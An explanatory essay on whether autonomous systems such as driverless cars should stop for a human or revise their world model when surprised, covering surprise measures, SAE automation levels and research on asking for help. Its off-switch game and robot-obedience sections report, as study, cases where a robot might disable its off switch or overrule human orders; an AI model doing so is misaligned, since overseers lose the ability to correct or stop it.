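# Whether automated systems should stop for a human or correct their own picture of the world when something unexpected happens

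## What it means for an automated system to be surprised, and what it can do next

An automated system that acts in the physical world, such as a driverless taxi or a hospital delivery robot, plans its moves using a world model, which is an internal representation of what is around it and what will happen next. No world model is complete, so sooner or later something happens that the model had assigned little or no probability. Some people think the system should then stop and hand control to a human. Others think it should correct its world model and carry on, and still others think it should reach a safe state first and consult humans afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, because they encounter unexpected events at speed and on public roads.

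Suppose a driverless car is approaching a junction at 50 kilometres an hour, about 14 metres every second. Its map shows a traffic light there, and its cameras find the light, but no lamp is on. The car's world model had predicted that the light would show red, amber or green, that drivers facing red would wait, and that drivers facing green would come through without slowing. The dark light contradicts only the first prediction, but the predictions about drivers depended on it, so the car can no longer rely on them to avoid a collision.

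Surprise here means a mismatch between what the world model predicted and what the sensors observed that is large enough to call for a response. A dark traffic light is a mild surprise. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's robotaxi software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then proceeds in turn, and occasionally sends a human a request to confirm this choice.

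### Two measures of surprise

Researchers measure the size of the mismatch in two standard ways, which can disagree completely about the same event.

Shannon surprise, named after the founder of information theory, Claude Shannon, depends only on the probability $p(x)$ that the model gave to the observation $x$:

$$S_{\text{Shannon}}(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

A certain outcome scores zero, a coin toss scores one bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event scores about ten.

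Bayesian surprise depends on how far the observation moves the system's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from a set of hypotheses $h$, each with a probability $P(h)$ before the observation and a probability $P(h \mid x)$ after it, which Bayes' rule supplies. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$S_{\text{Bayes}}(x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h \mid x)}{P(h)}$$

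Even a rare observation scores zero for surprise if it doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis. Itti and Baldi called their unit of surprise the "wow", which is a twofold change in the probability of a single hypothesis.

Now give the car some numbers, invented for the purpose. Its world model holds two hypotheses about the district: the power is on (probability 0.999) or the power is out (0.001). If the power is out, every light is dark. If the power is on, a given light is still dark one time in a thousand, because single signals fail. The probability of meeting a dark light is then

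$$0.999 \times 0.001 + 0.001 \times 1 \approx 0.002$$

and its Shannon surprise is $-\log_2 0.002$, or about 9.0 bits. Half of that 0.002 comes from the outage hypothesis, so Bayes' rule lifts the probability of an outage from 0.001 to about 0.5. The Bayesian surprise is

$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 4.5 - 0.5 = 4.0 \text{ bits.}$$

Small changes to the scene pull the two measures apart.

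| What the car observes | Probability the model gave it | Shannon surprise | Probability of an outage, before and after | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first dark light | 0.002 | 9.0 bits | 0.001, then 0.5 | 4.0 bits |
| A lorry hiding the light (equally probable with the power on or out) | 0.002 | 9.0 bits | 0.001, then 0.001 | 0 |
| A second dark light, at the next junction | 0.5 | 1.0 bit | 0.5, then 0.999 | 1.0 bit |
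| A third dark light | 0.999 | about 0.001 bits | 0.999, then almost 1 | about 0.001 bits |
| A first dark light, in a model with no outage hypothesis | 0.001 | 10.0 bits | no such belief | 0 |

The lorry is exactly as improbable as the dark light, but it provides no information about the power, and the car only has to wait for it to pass. Itti and Baldi describe the general case, in which an observation is very improbable under each of two rival hypotheses. An outlier detector will flag the observation, but this is a false alarm because the observation doesn't help decide between the hypotheses. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of Shannon surprise, using a dartboard as an example. Every spot on the board is an improbable place for a dart to land, but nobody learns anything from seeing it land there.

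At the third dark light, both measures have fallen almost to zero, although the junction is no easier to cross than the first one was. Surprise depends on new information, so it can fade while the danger remains. A car that took extra care only while its surprise was high would stop doing so just as it became nearly certain that the whole district had no working signals.

In real traffic, the quantities to predict are mostly the positions of other road users, which vary continuously, so a list of two hypotheses is not enough. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, 2023) describes how researchers at Waymo trained a neural network to output probability distributions over where each road user would be next, then compared those distributions with what happened. Measures that compare beliefs before and after an observation can detect surprise early. When a car ahead brakes hard, its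 present position has hardly changed, but its predicted position a few seconds later has changed a great deal. These measures also react to harmless information. If a car drives along a motorway with its indicator on, the driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch it off. Finding out which is true shifts beliefs, but neither discovery should surprise anyone. The team therefore built another measure that responds only when an outcome that had looked improbable becomes more probable. Dinparastdjadid suggests using these measures both in development and inside the driving system on the road.

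### Belief update and model revision

In the last row of the table, the car's world model does not include power cuts. The dark light scores ten bits of Shannon surprise, but no probability in the model changes because the model has no alternative hypothesis to shift probability to. More dark lights would not help. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by some factor, and a hypothesis that is absent from the model has a prior of zero, so it stays at zero. The car would treat ten dark lights in a row as ten unrelated faults, a coincidence with a probability of one in $10^{30}$.

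A belief update changes the probabilities that the system gives to possibilities already in its model, as in the jump from 0.001 to 0.5. A model revision changes the model itself by adding, for example, a new kind of object, rule or cause, such as "the power can fail across a district" in a model that lacked it. Every automated driving system must update its beliefs continuously from sensor data in order to drive. The dispute is about revision. Engineers built in the possibilities that an update chooses among and could test them beforehand, but a revision made on the road produces a system that nobody has tested in that form.

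Bayesian surprise is a poor signal for the cases where revision is needed, because Itti and Baldi define it over a given set of models and it can't detect what the set leaves out. Shannon surprise can, but it is also high for the lorry. Wang and colleagues add that each new observation moves the beliefs less as data accumulate, so the system grows "stubborn". Their example is the physicist Samuel Ting's discovery of the J particle, which lived far longer than other particles of its class. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, that one observation would hardly have changed anyone's beliefs about particle lifetimes, and people would have treated it as an anomaly. A driving system that had learned its probabilities from millions of working traffic lights would be similarly slow to revise them.

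The distinction between updating and revising is less sharp than the definitions suggest. If engineers give a world model a catch-all category, such as "unknown obstacle", the car can handle an object that no one foresaw with only a belief update. It raises the probability that an unknown obstacle is ahead, and it brakes. This works well for deciding whether to brake, but badly for predicting what the object will do next, which the car must do to drive past it.

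Some terms in the wider literature don't correspond exactly to these. *Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex* describes an experiment in which people had to look at dots that appeared on a circle, usually in the same part of it. An unexpected dot in a new colour meant that later dots would appear in the new place, while an unexpected grey dot was a one-off. Brain scans showed a single region, in the frontal cortex, that responded to the dots that signalled a move. The experimenters called this "model updating". In the terms used here it is belief update, since the participants could treat such a move as a normal part of the task.

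### Situational and fundamental surprise

Researchers who study war and industrial accidents have drawn a similar distinction. *Don't Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* takes it from Zvi Lanir, who wrote in 1986 about the Egyptian and Syrian attack that nearly overwhelmed Israel's forces in 1973. Situational surprise is like buying a lottery ticket and winning, which is rare but which every buyer knows can happen. Fundamental surprise is like winning without having bought a ticket, so the winner has to ask what sort of lottery this is.

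Whether a surprise is situational or fundamental depends on the system's world model as well as the event. A dark traffic light is a situational surprise for a car whose model includes power cuts and a fundamental one for a car whose model does not. Engineers can therefore turn fundamental surprises into situational ones by anticipating them, which is much of the work of building a driving system.

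*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why developers will never predict every event a system might meet. People will invent new objects after the system is deployed, and owners will use it in places its developers never considered. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money, and no test can cover every combination of the events they do include. Attackers look for events the developers did not prepare for. Marron and colleagues do not consider the problem hopeless, because humans also meet situations for which nobody trained them, and courts still judge their conduct by what a reasonable person would have done.

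Woods, Dekker and colleagues describe the right reaction to a fundamental surprise as "expanding the language of description", which is close to what model revision means for a machine. People find this hard. They tend to leave their general picture alone and explain the event by a local cause, which they can nearly always find if they accept enough coincidences. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise* reports such an incident in the computer systems of a health-care organisation. People explained it as a component failure before they formed any deeper explanation, and the order of the explanations affected what they learned. The car that logs ten dark traffic lights as ten faulty signals makes the same error.

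### The possible responses

A surprised system can continue as planned, slow down, stop, ask somebody, hand over control, or revise its model. It can also combine these responses. At the dark traffic light, a car might stop at the line, ask a remote helper whether the signal is really out, and then go on.

Slowing down gives a system more time to observe. Marron and colleagues propose the general rule "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", where the meaning of "slow" depends on the machine. For a car on a motorway it would be a lower speed, and for a robot on a factory floor it could be an immediate halt. They also suggest that a system should probe what it does not recognise. A factory vehicle that finds a large object across its path could nudge it to learn whether it is an empty cardboard box. A car in traffic has far fewer opportunities to experiment like this.

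Developers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop in uncertain situations, Fortune (2025) reported. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the relevant terms. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task while engaged. A minimal risk condition (MRC) is a stable, stopped state to which a person or an ADS brings the vehicle when the trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the driving that gets the vehicle to that state, and ranges from braking in the lane to leaving the motorway traffic and returning to a depot.

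Handing over is different from stopping, although public discussion often conflates the two. The system can stop the vehicle by itself, whereas handing over changes who is driving and may happen while the vehicle keeps moving. Two examples from SAE International show that each can happen without the other. In one, an automated system built for motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene that it cannot handle. It sends a takeover request, which is a signal for the person in the vehicle to resume driving (SAE International calls it a "request to intervene"), and the person steers round the wreckage without the car ever reaching a minimal risk condition. In the other, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a failure, switches on its hazard lights, parks at the roadside and summons help, and nobody takes over the driving.

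A system that asks for advice stays in control. SAE International uses the term "remote assistance" for cases where a distant human supplies information or advice while the automated driving system (ADS) continues to do all the driving. In the standard's example, a car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the distant human takes control, steering and braking in real time over a wireless link, and can overrule the ADS.

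### Which human, and who must respond

"Leave it to a human" can therefore refer to different people. The person in the seat is close to the controls but may be reading or asleep. The remote helper is at work and alert, but sees the scene through cameras and may have other cars waiting. The engineer changes the software afterwards, which is too late for the car now at the junction but can do a good deal for every later car. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo announced a fleet-wide change that gives its cars more information about regional outages. If the earlier software had no variable for such an outage, this change is model revision by humans, and the cars can treat news of the next power cut as an ordinary belief update.

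The level of automation determines whether anyone must act and, if so, which of these people. SAE International distinguishes six levels, which reduce to four cases here.

| Level | Who drives | Who must respond when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A human, with or without driver support | The human driver, immediately and without waiting for an alert |
| 3 | The ADS, within set conditions | A person who stays ready to answer a takeover request |
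| 4 | The ADS, within set conditions | The ADS, which must reach a minimal risk condition by itself |
| 5 | The ADS, wherever a human driver could manage | The ADS, as at level 4 |

The set conditions are the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day. Leaving the ODD is one reason to stop or hand over, but many surprises happen inside it. SAE International gives the example of a level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane markings. The system continues through a short stretch of worn-away markings by following its map and the vehicle in front, but sends a takeover request when the markings disappear again for longer. The standard leaves the ADS to determine when a change in conditions has become serious enough, so much depends on how well the system can assess its own situation.

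At level 4, unlike level 3, safety no longer depends on a person's response. A car that stops in a live traffic lane and waits there for remote advice is hard to place at either level. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a vehicle belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits, but that level 3 is arguably the better label if it pauses in the lane in a way that a human driver would not. He has pressed for years for the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. The standard's current text does not clearly support his reading, since it allows that reaching such a condition may mean stopping within the current path of travel. His point still holds, because a stop that depends on someone else to end it safely is an incomplete response.

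### What the choice turns on

A system must detect a mismatch before it can choose whether to stop, hand over or revise its model. But if its model doesn't include power cuts, the dark light looks much like a passing lorry by either measure. If systems cannot reliably tell a missing hypothesis from a rare event, every policy that begins "when surprised" has an unreliable trigger, and they will stop too often or not at all.

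SAE International expects a level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after a takeover request. In five seconds the car in the example covers about 70 metres, enough to reach and cross the junction. Even a good driver can't help at this junction if he needs longer than that to understand the scene.

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the system stops. A car that waits at the line before a dark junction probably does no harm, but if it stops in the middle of the junction or in the fast lane of a motorway, it becomes an obstacle that other road users don't expect.

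When a system revises its own model, the change can help or harm, depending on whether it is right. Suppose engineers left power cuts out of a self-driving car's model, and the car added them itself after passing several traffic lights that looked dark. If the power really is out, the car now drives better than before. But if the lights looked dark because its camera lens was dirty, the car will stop at a working red light and then drive through it.

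## The case for stopping and handing control to a human

The argument for stopping and letting a human decide is that a large surprise is evidence that the system's world model is wrong, and any confidence the system computes is unreliable if its model is wrong. A human has information that did not come from the model, and can also answer for the decision.

### How a surprise undermines the system's confidence

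Suppose that the world model of the car at the dark junction lacks something important at one junction in a hundred (these numbers are invented too). Suppose also that something as odd as an unlit traffic light turns up at one in a thousand junctions where the model is complete, and at one in ten where it is not. By Bayes' rule, seeing one such oddity raises the probability that the model lacks something important from 1% to about 50%. If a lorry were hiding the light instead, that probability would stay at 1%.

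The model may still put the chance of a safe crossing at 0.999, but that figure holds only if the model is complete. The full calculation is

$$P(\text{safe}) = 0.5 \times 0.999 + 0.5 \times P(\text{safe} \mid \text{model incomplete})$$

The car can't compute the last term, because its only tool for predicting traffic is the model in question. It can determine only that the probability of a safe crossing is between 0.5 and 1.

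When traffic lights go dark, a person in the car may notice that the shop windows and street lamps are dark too, and realise that the power is out. The person's judgment helps most if their mistakes are independent of the car's. If each independently misjudges one junction in ten, both are wrong at only one in a hundred. But a remote helper who sees the junction through the car's dirty camera will probably make the same mistake as the car.

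Answerability is a weaker reason to hand over control than it seems, and it applies only if the person has a real chance to decide. After a crash, investigators can ask a driver what he saw and why he acted as he did, and a court can find him negligent. But a manufacturer can answer for its software too, and a driver who received control two seconds before the impact would be answering for something he could not change.

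### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expresses the core of the argument mathematically. It works out when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off, and the same calculation shows when a system should ask before acting.

The robot is considering an action worth $U_a$ to the human, but it doesn't know $U_a$ exactly. It can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which yields $U_a$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0. The robot tries to get the human as much value as possible.

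Let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-30) = 2$$

If it waits for a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one:

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

Asking is worth 6 more than acting, which is the expected loss (0.2 × 30) that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational human never has a lower expected value than the better of the other two options. Its expected value is strictly higher whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns from the human's decision whether $U_a$ is positive or negative, and asking carries no penalty in this game.

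The result depends on a link between the human's choice and the value of the action. If the off switch worked at random, waiting would never beat the best alternative. In the example, a switch that randomly stopped the robot half the time would reduce the value of waiting to 1, less than the 2 from acting.

### A human who makes mistakes or takes time

Now let the human judge wrongly with probability $e$, whichever kind of action it is. A good action then goes ahead with probability $1-e$, and a bad one with probability $e$:

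$$0.8 \times (1-e) \times 10 + 0.2 \times e \times (-30) = 8 - 14e$$

Asking is better than acting as long as $8 - 14e$ is greater than 2, which holds while the human's error rate $e$ is below about 43%. If waiting lowers the expected payoff by $c$, asking is better only while $c$ is less than $6 - 14e$.

| How often the human is wrong | Value of asking, before any cost of delay | Delay cost at which asking stops being better |
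|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 6 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 43% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | Asking is already worse |

A fairly unreliable human is worth asking here because the robot is quite unsure and the bad outcome would lose three times as much as the good one would gain. Suppose instead that the robot's world model leaves out power cuts, so it puts the probability that the action is good at 0.99. It then calculates that acting is worth 9.6 and asking is worth $9.9 - 10.2e$, so it will not ask a human who is wrong more than about 3% of the time. If the true probability is still 0.8, this is a serious error, because asking a human who is wrong 10% of the time would more than triple the expected value. A wrong model can therefore cause a system to make the wrong decision about whether to ask, as well as about what to do.

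Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot does best when its level of uncertainty matches its evidence. A robot that is more uncertain than that is more willing to wait for the human, but beyond a certain point it produces less value, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

They also considered a human whose mistakes depend on what is at stake. This human allows an action with probability

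$$\pi(U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U_a/\beta}}$$

where the $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. With $\beta = 10$, the human in the example would wrongly block the good action 27% of the time but would let the bad one through only 5% of the time. Asking would be worth about 5.6, compared with 4.9 for a human who made as many mistakes overall but spread them evenly.

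If the robot's belief about $U_a$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from asking is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. So asking helps when the robot is uncertain and the human responds to the action's value, but not when the robot has good reason to favour one option and the human is likely to overrule it anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any distribution of robot beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

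The game doesn't quite match the car's situation, because its robot is uncertain about what the human wants, whereas the car at the junction knows what its passenger wants and is uncertain about the traffic. The calculation still applies if the human knows more about the traffic than the car does, but that needs evidence. The human in the game is also the robot's only source of information about $U_a$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. A car that edges forward for a better view of the junction is using another source, though it needn't disable anything.

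### Obeying a fallible human

If humans make mistakes, perhaps a system should sometimes overrule them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car that should yield when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

One study compared a robot that carries out every order with a robot that treats orders as evidence of what the human wants. The second robot estimates how much the human values various features of an outcome, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate. If its model of the human is right and it uses the evidence optimally, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. It can discount a single bad order because it has many others to compare it with. The less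 rational the human, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly because the orders are noisier.

A robot may disobey a good order when its model lacks a feature that the human cares about. Suppose a car models only a preference for speed, and its passenger can order 30, 50 or 70 kilometres an hour. Under that model, 70 is best if the passenger likes speed and 30 is best if he dislikes it. Because 50 is never best, the car treats an order for 50 as a mistake, when in fact the passenger wants to arrive on time without skidding. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still outperformed the blindly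 obedient one.

Milli and colleagues also devised a test for features missing from the robot's model. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether an estimate of the person's preferences based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the model has all the features, the estimate should nearly always do so, because almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences. If too many orders fail this check, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one that skipped the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

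The test detects surprise in a person's orders instead of on the road. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually build robots that judge when to obey, but that for now robots should err on the side of obedience. This supports handing over control only while models are incomplete, and the case for obedience weakens as they improve. The advice fits the dark junction well because a large surprise suggests that the model is incomplete. The simulations also represented people with equations whose errors followed a simple pattern, which real drivers' errors may not follow.

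### How often a learning system must ask

A system that had to ask a human before every decision would have little automation. Researchers at Berkeley have therefore studied whether a system can begin by asking for help and gradually stop asking, without doing irreparable damage in the meantime.

An automated system can't learn by trial and error which actions lead to permanent ruin. An action it has never tried might lead to permanent success or permanent ruin, and without further assumptions the system can't tell from experience which it will be. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that a system can recover from any mistake, but a car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

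*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a system that faces a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts by itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as irreparable harm, and the system's overall chance is the product of these probabilities. Small risks therefore accumulate. A system that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps.

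Their first result is that, in the worst case, any system that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. The right action in each section is independent of the right action in the others, so advice about one is useless elsewhere. If the sections outnumber the questions, the system has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long enough run a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

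The system can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. It also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, which means that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$|\mu(s, \pi(s)) - \mu(s, \pi(s'))| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi(s)$ is the mentor's action in situation $s$, and $L$ is a constant that limits how fast the advice gets worse as situations $s$ and $s'$ grow further apart.

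The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. In each new situation, it uses these rules to pick an action, then measures how far the situation is from the nearest earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action. If the distance is too large, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep its weights accurate. Over a long enough run, the system becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the proportion of situations in which it asks falls towards zero.

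A system could be safe and useless, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to systems that must also perform their task well. Over $T$ decisions, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. The next table shows what this means if the constant factors, which depend on the problem, are left out.

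| Quantities describing a situation | Share of decisions that need a question, over a million decisions | Decisions before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 3 | 18% | $10^{16}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

A road junction takes far more than ten numbers to describe. These figures come from an upper limit, so a real system might ask less often, and Plaut and colleagues expect that some initial training data would help considerably. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They have proved that, in principle, a system with a good mentor can become self-sufficient without making irreparable errors.

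Two of their assumptions matter a great deal for a car. The first is that the algorithm can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, which amounts to having a perfect detector that nobody has built. The second is that the mentor's answer arrives before the system has to act, and that the situation doesn't change while the system waits.

The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI where no such mentor exists. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) accepts that a capable mentor may be too costly or impractical at scale, and studies a system that has nobody to ask. In unfamiliar situations, this system can only follow a standard policy or do nothing.

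### A car that suspends its main program

Engineers have also built systems that call on a human when their model fails. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, describes an "introspective" vehicle. Its main program plans a route as if nothing were blocking the road, and separate programs, called exception handlers, deal with obstacles.

The main program runs for a fixed period, then reports whether something seems to be in the way and whether it is moving. A supervising program then updates the probabilities of four possibilities: a clear road, an obstacle that will stay where it is, one that stops and starts, and one that behaves unpredictably. If the road is probably clear, the main program continues. If an obstacle is probable, the supervising program suspends the main program and starts the handler for that kind of obstacle, which passes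 a parked car at once, passes a rubbish lorry cautiously, or waits for an animal to move. If no possibility is probable enough to act on, the car can wait or edge forward to collect more data. When the car meets an obstacle that no handler covers, it transfers control to the driver. The main program resumes once the obstacle is out of the way.

Keeping the handlers separate makes the problem small enough to solve. Svegliato and colleagues calculate that a single model covering 30 intersections and three kinds of obstacle would have over a million states, too many for the best available methods. This growth in size is one reason a car's main model will always leave things out.

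The design was tested on a route with twelve obstacles: three from each of three kinds, and three that the car could not recognise. Without any handlers or human help, all twelve could have led to a collision or an endless wait. The car completed the route with help from the driver, and it needed less help as more handlers were added.

| Obstacles the car handles by itself | Transfers to the driver | Share of time the car drives itself | Time for the route |
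|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 51.4% | 750 seconds |
| Stationary | 9 | 60.3% | 700 seconds |
| Stationary, stop-and-start | 6 | 72.0% | 650 seconds |
| Stationary, stop-and-start, unpredictable | 3 | 84.3% | 600 seconds |

Each time the car avoided transferring control to a human, it saved nearly 17 seconds. Svegliato and colleagues also ran the full system in a prototype on a real road, where it dealt with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian.

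The results give only limited support for handing control to a human. The design assumes that the driver can deal with any obstacle, so the experiment did not test how well humans handle surprises. Svegliato and colleagues also want to reduce human involvement and regard the driver as a fallback for situations engineers have not yet covered. That role is still important, because the car passed the three unrecognised obstacles to the driver however many handlers it had.

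### A system that earns its autonomy

Engineers decide in advance what the introspective vehicle may handle alone. The system in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) instead learns this from the people who supervise it. For each action in each situation, it chooses one of four options: a human performs the action, a human approves it beforehand, a human watches and overrides if necessary, or the system acts alone.

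The designers first limit which arrangements the system may use, with tighter limits where a failure would be more serious. The system then plans its task, favoring plans that require less effort from the human. As it works, it records whether the human approves, refuses, overrides or does nothing, and uses this record to predict how the human will respond next time. When the predictions suggest that a different arrangement would be more efficient, the system must get the human's permission before trying it.

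In one simulation, a robot delivered parcels across a campus with busy crossings and doors that it was not always allowed to open. At first it asked for approval before 46% of its actions. After 150 deliveries on the same route and about 275 responses from a human, it had stopped asking. It performed 87.5% of its actions alone and left the rest to the human. In another simulation, a car learned to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. After fewer than 60 human responses, it chose the most efficient way to divide the work with the human in almost 90% of situations.

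These figures measure how well the system learned what its supervisor would accept, not how safely it drove. Basich and colleagues define competence as a property of the human and the machine together, and they say that a supervisor who misunderstands the machine may hold it back. A supervisor who trusts it too much could presumably let it do more than it safely can.

The design handles one kind of gap in the world model fairly well. Suppose a robot can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and its model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of door. A human who approves only the doors that push open will seem to the robot to be answering at random. The robot can't discover the reason, but it can learn not to rely on its own judgement at doors, and it keeps involving the human. However, it learns this from many encounters with doors, so the method offers little help with something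 that happens only once.

### The cost of stopping

The theory's weakest point is its assumption that stopping does no harm. In the off-switch game, an action that the human approves is worth exactly as much after the wait as before it, and switching the robot off is worth exactly 0. The assumption is roughly true for a software agent that waits for its user's approval to delete a folder, since the folder will still be there in an hour, but not for a car in traffic, which can be hit while it waits.

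Giving the stopped state a value of 0 only fixes the point from which other values are measured, so carrying on has a negative value only when stopping is better. Suppose that stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is as bad as the worst outcome in the example, −30. Relative to stopping, carrying on is then worth +40 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Even a perfect human would have no reason to block the action, and any mistake or delay would make asking worse than acting.

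The other work relies on similar assumptions. The system in *Learning When Not to Learn* can always choose to do nothing, but a car moving at 100 kilometres an hour doesn't have that option. Svegliato and colleagues prove that their vehicle can deal with every obstacle it has a handler for, and the proof assumes the car can always avoid a collision by stopping.

Basich and colleagues took the danger of stopping into account. Their car must get approval to enter the oncoming lane while it is still waiting behind the obstacle. Once it is in that lane, it can't safely stop to wait for an answer, and another vehicle may have taken the space behind it. From then on, it either hands over control or drives while a human watches and can override it. Asking early works well for risks the car can foresee, but a surprise may come when it is already in the oncoming lane.

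## The case for letting the system revise its own model and continue

A system can stop and ask for help only if someone is there to answer and waiting is safe. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) describes an unmanned underwater vehicle that works reliably near the surface in one coastal area, then enters a region its designers did not foresee. Unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers, strong currents can push it off course, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent can degrade its batteries. If it switched off its motors and waited for advice, the current would carry it away. Langley wants the vehicle to recognise that it has left its area of expertise, then adapt fast enough to avoid disaster and continue its mission, an ability he calls "radical autonomy".

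### The limits of a system that can only stop

Langley expects every deployed system to reach the limits of its knowledge eventually, whether engineers wrote that knowledge by hand or trained the system on large datasets. A system that can only stop fails when this happens, and it will fail again the next time because it learns nothing from stopping.

Marron and colleagues give the example of motorists in the 2011 tsunami in Japan who saw the wave, made U-turns and drove away. A car that stopped to ask for help would have stayed in the water's path. They propose giving systems broad rules such as "when sensing danger, get away", which a car could follow even if it had no information about tsunamis. Some of the drivers probably never saw the wave and copied the cars in front, which an automated car could also do. If its lane is empty and the next one has a long queue, it should probably join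 the queue, because the other drivers may know that the empty lane is blocked.

Marron and colleagues also want systems to be able to record things they can't classify. Many programs store an object only as a member of some class, so they misclassify or drop an object that fits none. The alternative is to store the object's properties first. A system with no entry for snakes can still record that something crawls, and if it treats any crawling creature as dangerous, it will keep its distance.

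A system that revises its own model can still ask a human for help. Marron and colleagues list this among the skills a system should have, and they suggest that a car trained to drive on the right might stop or hand over control in a country that drives on the left. But somebody must first decide who should answer, what skills that person needs and what the car should tell them.

A moving car also can't avoid relying on its world model, since even braking depends on an estimate of how well the tyres grip. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) gives the example of a car that doesn't know whether the road ahead is slippery. It has to keep driving for the moment, because it can't stop instantly and shouldn't try. If it then slips and leaves the road, it must reassess its situation at once to plan the next few seconds.

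### The revision cycle

Goal-driven autonomy is the classic design for a system that responds to its own failed predictions. *A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (2018) describes a system that monitors its expectations while it carries out a plan, detects discrepancies, explains them and forms new goals. Langley's version has separate components for performing the task, monitoring, diagnosis and repair. His underwater vehicle can illustrate the whole cycle.

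The cycle begins with a prediction, such as that the vehicle's heading will stay the same when it moves forward. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) gives a simple way to do this, in which each action's definition names its expected effects and the planner fills in their values. After the action, a monitoring program compares these values with what happened. Designers choose which effects to check, so the program will miss changes in anything they leave out.

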